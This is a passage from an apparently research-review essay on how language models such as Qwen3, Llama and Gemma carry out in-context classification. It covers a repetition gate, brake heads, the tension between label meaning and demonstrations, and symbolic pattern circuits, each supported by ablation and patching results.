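In both rows, a matching label gets 2.7 times as much attention as a non-matching one. Opening the gate makes the head collect much more from the labels without changing which labels get the most attention. So repetition can determine whether the model uses its demonstrations, and the query's class determines which label it picks.

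Measurements in Qwen roughly match this description. One strong reader head put 91% of its attention on the sink when no label repeated and 21% when labels did. Gao and Gao added the gate signal, at its natural strength, to prompts without repeats. In three strong readers, the ratio of attention on the sink to attention on a matching label fell by factors of about 6, 26 and 38. Adding a random signal of the same size had almost no effect. The gate signal also sharpened the preference for matching labels, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

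Attention to matching labels does not keep increasing with more repeats. In another test of the same head, six matching labels together received 18% of its attention, and nine received 19%. The formula with constants fitted to twelve demonstrations predicts a larger share, and it overestimated the attention in more than 90% of heads when the prompt had eighteen demonstrations.

### How good is the evidence for the gate?

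The gate signal was about +18 in prompts with repeated labels and −21 in prompts without them. Removing the sixteen duplicate-token heads lowered it from +18.3 to −0.3, while removing sixteen random heads lowered it only to +17.5. Removing the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores lowered it to +14.0, so ordinary induction heads are not the main source of the signal.

The duplicate-token heads thus account for about half the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. Even this share is uncertain, because removing the same heads in a later experiment on new prompts lowered the signal only from +18 to +13, and Gao and Gao don't reconcile the two results.

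Removing the duplicate-token heads also had a modest effect on answers. Qwen's margin on prompts with repeated labels fell by 0.28 nats, so the odds of the correct label fell by about a quarter. Adding the gate signal back restored nearly all of the loss. In SmolLM3 the margin rose by 0.90 nats. In Llama it fell by 0.39, but this figure combines prompts with and without repeats, so it doesn't show that a gate closed. Gao and Gao count only the Qwen result as support and suggest that these heads also carry other information in the other two models.

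Adding or subtracting the signal gives better evidence. In Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, adding it to prompts without repeats raised the margin by 0.95 to 1.75 nats. In the 4-billion-parameter model, adding it at its natural strength raised the margin by an uncertain 0.25 nats, and adding it at double strength raised the margin by 0.78. Subtracting the signal from prompts with repeats lowered the margin at all four sizes. A signal of this kind clearly affects the answer, though its origin is only partly known.

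How the signal affects the answer is also partly unknown. Gao and Gao blocked it from reaching twenty of the reader heads in Qwen3-4B, but this removed only a quarter to a third of its effect.

Llama's gate is much weaker than Qwen's. Llama answered with a label in 67% of the prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. In Llama, the heads with the highest induction scores seem to keep some readers' attention on the sink, since removing these heads moved that attention to the labels and raised the margin by about a nat. If these heads drove few-shot answers by copying, we would expect removing them to lower the margin.

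### Why would a model learn to wait for a repeat?

A repeated label is a sign that the prompt contains a consistent system of labels. Most text with an arrow has no such system, so a model that copied something after every arrow would often be wrong.

Gao and Gao tested this idea by training a small transformer with 3.4 million parameters on artificial labelling tasks. When retrieving a label was always correct, no gate formed, and the model did equally well with and without repeated labels. They then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five training runs learned this task, and all four developed a gate, with margins of about 9 nats on prompts with repeats and 2 nats on prompts without. Pushing the gate signal toward "no repeat" cut the margin to about 1 nat in two of the runs, but in the other two it had little more effect than a random push.

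The experiment shows that training can make repetition a cue for using the demonstrations. Qwen plausibly learned its gate from natural text for the same reason, but the experiment doesn't show this. Aoyama and colleagues similarly found that induction heads form more readily when copying is reliable than when chances to copy are merely frequent.

A gate might also help explain why LLaMA-65B showed no bias toward D after a single demonstration with the answer D, but did after two or more. With one demonstration, no answer has repeated yet. Nobody has looked for a gate in LLaMA-65B, however, and GPT-3 often repeated the label of a single demonstration, so not every model needs to see an answer twice before repeating it.

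The OLMo-2 (2024) release includes versions saved during training. Copying a repeated label appeared first, followed by holding back when no label repeated, and then matching by class. The 7-billion-parameter model could match by class by 630 billion tokens of training, but the 1-billion-parameter model never learned to. In the word-ending experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model, the misleading example lost its dominance between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The tasks differ and the saved versions are far apart, but the results suggest that copying gives way to more selective use of the prompt at a similar stage in both tasks.

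### Heads that suppress the latest label

The reader heads have a recency bias of their own. Other things being equal, the last label in the prompt gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. A typical reader head's bias toward the right class is weaker, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times. If the only matching labels came early, the last label could get the most attention even though its sentence belonged to the other class.

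In Qwen, 24 attention heads in layers 22 to 34 counteract the bias toward the most recent label by lowering that label's probability. Gao and Gao call these heads brakes. Without them, the model preferred the most recent label, much as GPT-3 did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

Removing the brakes also raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing 24 random heads. The brakes lower the model's average margin for the right answer, but they also make its answer depend less on the order of the demonstrations. The larger margin without them doesn't help on prompts where the last label is wrong.

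The correction isn't perfect. Shuffling the demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but it changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. This fits the finding that order still affects accuracy in recent models.

Llama also has brakes, but testing its heads one at a time would miss them. Removing any single head changed its margin by at most 0.12 nats, while removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90. It is unclear how training produces brakes. Gao and Gao expected extra training on long prompts to strengthen the brakes in Qwen, because recency bias does more harm in long prompts, but the brakes had about the same effect as after extra training on short prompts.

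### How complete is the circuit?

If the circuit is complete, it should work without the model's other heads. Gao and Gao tested this by keeping the heads they had identified and replacing every other head's output at the query with its output from a similar prompt. They used natural sentences, which come closest to the hard case, and the model had to separate animals from food, English from Spanish, questions from statements, or good experiences from bad ones.

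With the labels "foo" and "bar", keeping the identified heads left Qwen's margin within 0.05 nats of normal. The margin fell by 0.58 nats in Llama and 0.82 in SmolLM3, compared with about 1.5 when a random set of heads of the same size was kept. The identified heads therefore account for much of the retrieval even when the classes depend on meaning.

The test changed heads only at the query, so the label positions had already received their classes in the normal way. It shows that the identified heads can retrieve a label, but not that they can build the information stored at the label positions. The final set for Qwen is also large, at 189 of 1,152 heads. The model did better on the original prompts with only those heads than with all of them, because many of the omitted heads reduce performance. The reduced model is therefore not a faithful copy of the full one.

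*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a step that this circuit mostly leaves out. In Gemma 2-2B (2024), the lower layers build a representation of each demonstration that depends on earlier ones, and the higher layers combine these representations to identify the task. The first step matters more for some tasks than others, and its importance may grow when examples are ambiguous. Storing one class beside each label could be enough for clear categories such as food and animals, but it might not be when one demonstration changes how the model should interpret the next.

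Gao and Gao limit their claims to classifying short sentences, mostly into two classes, with at most twelve demonstrations. They did not study long answers or instructions, and they found no step that resembles fitting a rule by gradient descent. That finding doesn't rule out such steps in the regression problems that von Oswald and colleagues studied, where the answer isn't a label in the prompt.

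### When labels already mean something

Labels such as "animal" and "food" add a pull from the meaning of the words. To measure it, Gao and Gao wrote each prompt twice, once with the natural labels and once with them exchanged, so that sentences about food had the label "animal". In both versions, the correct answer is the one that the demonstrations call for. Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows word meaning. Then

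$$\text{natural margin} = R + P, \qquad \text{exchanged margin} = R - P.$$

$R$ is half the sum of the two margins, and $P$ is half their difference. The table shows $R$ and $P$, in nats, for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | $R$ (demonstrations) | $P$ (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
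| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two pulls cancel out when the labels are swapped. Both grow with model size, but the pull of the demonstrations grows faster, so the largest model usually prefers the answer that fits the demonstrations. The combined effect of the heads that suppress word meaning also grows with model size, from 1.7 to 4.0 nats, but the gate shows no such trend.

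Much of the effect of word meaning comes from outside the circuit. Removing most of Qwen3-4B's multilayer perceptrons lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by 1.1 nats with made-up labels. This fits Crosbie and Shutova's finding that removing induction heads does more damage when the labels are "Foo" and "Bar" than when they are "Positive" and "Negative".

Instruction training strengthened the influence of both the demonstrations and word meaning in Qwen3-4B, to 7.30 and 6.75 nats respectively, but left them almost as evenly matched as before. An instruction-trained model can therefore be much more confident with natural labels and still have no strong preference between labels when they are swapped.

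The same conflict appears in accuracy scores. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews from SST-2. Accuracy was 90.4% without demonstrations and 92.5% with eight correctly labeled ones. When all eight labels were flipped, the model gave the true label for 47.4% of the reviews and the flipped label for the rest.

Krishna Kumar concludes that a few demonstrations can't override what labels mean in models of this size. That seems too strong, since the demonstrations changed nearly half the answers. Their effect also grew with the number of flipped demonstrations, and the experiment stopped at eight. It would be more accurate to say that the demonstrations and the labels' meanings had about equal influence, as in the smaller Qwen models.

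### Following a pattern whatever the words

Another circuit separates words from their roles even more sharply. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B (2024) on groups of three random words in an ABA pattern ("cat sun cat") or an ABB pattern ("cat sun sun"). The model saw two complete groups, then had to finish a third made of new words. It was right 95% of the time, although the answer had not appeared in either of the first two groups.

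They identified three kinds of attention head:

- **Symbol abstraction heads** attend from the third word of each demonstration to its earlier copy. They pass on the position of the copy within the group, which gives the word its role, A or B.
- **Symbolic induction heads** use the roles in the demonstrations to predict which role comes next.
- **Retrieval heads** find the word that has this role in the unfinished group and copy it.

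To find the heads that carry roles, researchers patched activations between prompts such as "cat sun cat" and "sun cat cat". The final "cat" has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. To find the heads that carry the word itself, they swapped the two words in the unfinished group.

The heads that predict the role differ from ordinary induction heads. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores but 0.82 with function-vector scores. Removing the highest-ranked heads of any of the three kinds soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas removing low-ranked heads did so only when almost all of them were gone. The roles are not completely abstract, however, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words.

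Repetition here defines the pattern rather than reinforcing a word. The model has to detect that "cat" has occurred twice without making "cat" more probable in the next group. A symbol abstraction head finds an exact copy of a word and passes on the copy's position. Similarly, the duplicate-token heads in the labelling circuit find an exact copy of a label and pass on the fact that one exists.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (September 2026) tracks this circuit in Gemma 2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B as the number of demonstrations grows. On ABA patterns, Gemma was right 17% of the time after one demonstration and 99% after ten. Many of the same heads already contributed after one demonstration, and their effects grew up to eightfold.

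Patching the outputs of these heads from a ten-demonstration prompt into a one-demonstration prompt raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88%. Patching them into a prompt with only two words and no demonstrations raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Given the same two words, the model produced the first word when the patch came from an ABA prompt and the second when it came from an ABB prompt. So the patched activations supplied the rule, and the model could apply it without any repeated examples in the prompt.

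Wessel also patched the symbolic induction heads from prompts that shared no words with the new one. In Llama, this worked as well as patching from a prompt with shared words, with 83% accuracy in both cases. It produced about two thirds of the improvement in Gemma and half in Qwen. These heads therefore pass on mostly a rule, mixed in some models with information about particular words.

The labelling circuit and the pattern circuit seem to share parts. In Qwen3-4B, three of Wessel's five highest-ranked retrieval heads after one demonstration are also among Gao and Gao's five strongest readers. Two sets of five heads drawn at random from 1,152 would almost never overlap this much. Choosing a role and choosing a class may be different computations that feed the same copying heads.

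Training data influences whether a model learns roles or word statistics. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) trained small transformers on ABA and ABB patterns and measured how often replacing the internal signal for one role with the signal for the other switched the answer. When the models first reached 95% accuracy, the replacement almost never switched the answer with a vocabulary of 100 words and almost always did with 500 or more. Raising the number of rules from two to ten made it switch the answer 95% of the time even with 100 words.

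They also trained models on text in which some words always had the role A and others always had the role B, then reversed these roles in the test. When every word had a fixed role in training, models with a small vocabulary failed, while models with a large vocabulary still followed the rule. The small-vocabulary models had apparently learned where each word goes. Small-vocabulary models did develop roles when trained for much longer on ordinary patterns.

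These small models reproduced only the symbol abstraction heads, not the other two kinds, so they are an incomplete guide to large models. But they do show that a model learns the simpler solution when that solution works on its training text, so evidence that one model uses token statistics doesn't rule out that another uses roles.

### What is left for repetition to explain

In the hard case, repetition can make the model use its demonstrations and limit its answer to the labels they contain. But to choose between two equally common labels, the model has to match the new sentence to demonstrations of the same class.

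*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly the demonstrated labels can limit the answer. The task was to label a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". Liu replaced the labels in eight demonstrations with the nonsense words "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", some of them used twice. Although these words carried no information about the animals, four models gave them 42 to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

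Liu argues that this result is inconsistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, under which varied nonsense should carry no information. But nonsense labels do show which words the writer uses as labels, so a Bayesian learner could favour them too. Token reinforcement explains the result equally well, because every demonstration puts one of the five words after the same formatting token.

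When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters labelled descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time. With a balanced set of labels, they were right 51 to 86% of the time. Liu examined Llama-3.2-1B with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into word probabilities. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" was more probable than "cat" almost every time, but by layer 14 it never was. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and that later layers then override it.

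The test items in this comparison all described dogs, so a middle layer that favoured the word "dog" whatever the description would also look perfect. Running the logit lens on descriptions of cats would show whether the layer does this. With balanced labels, this model scored only 51%, which is another reason to doubt that it reliably found the right answer.

The collapse may be caused as much by a missing label as by a repeated one. If every demonstration is labeled "cat", "dog" doesn't appear in the prompt, so a circuit that retrieves labels has no correct label to copy for a dog description. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on dog descriptions was 0% with eight "cat" labels but 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog". If only the number of repetitions mattered, the model should have strongly favored "cat" in both cases.
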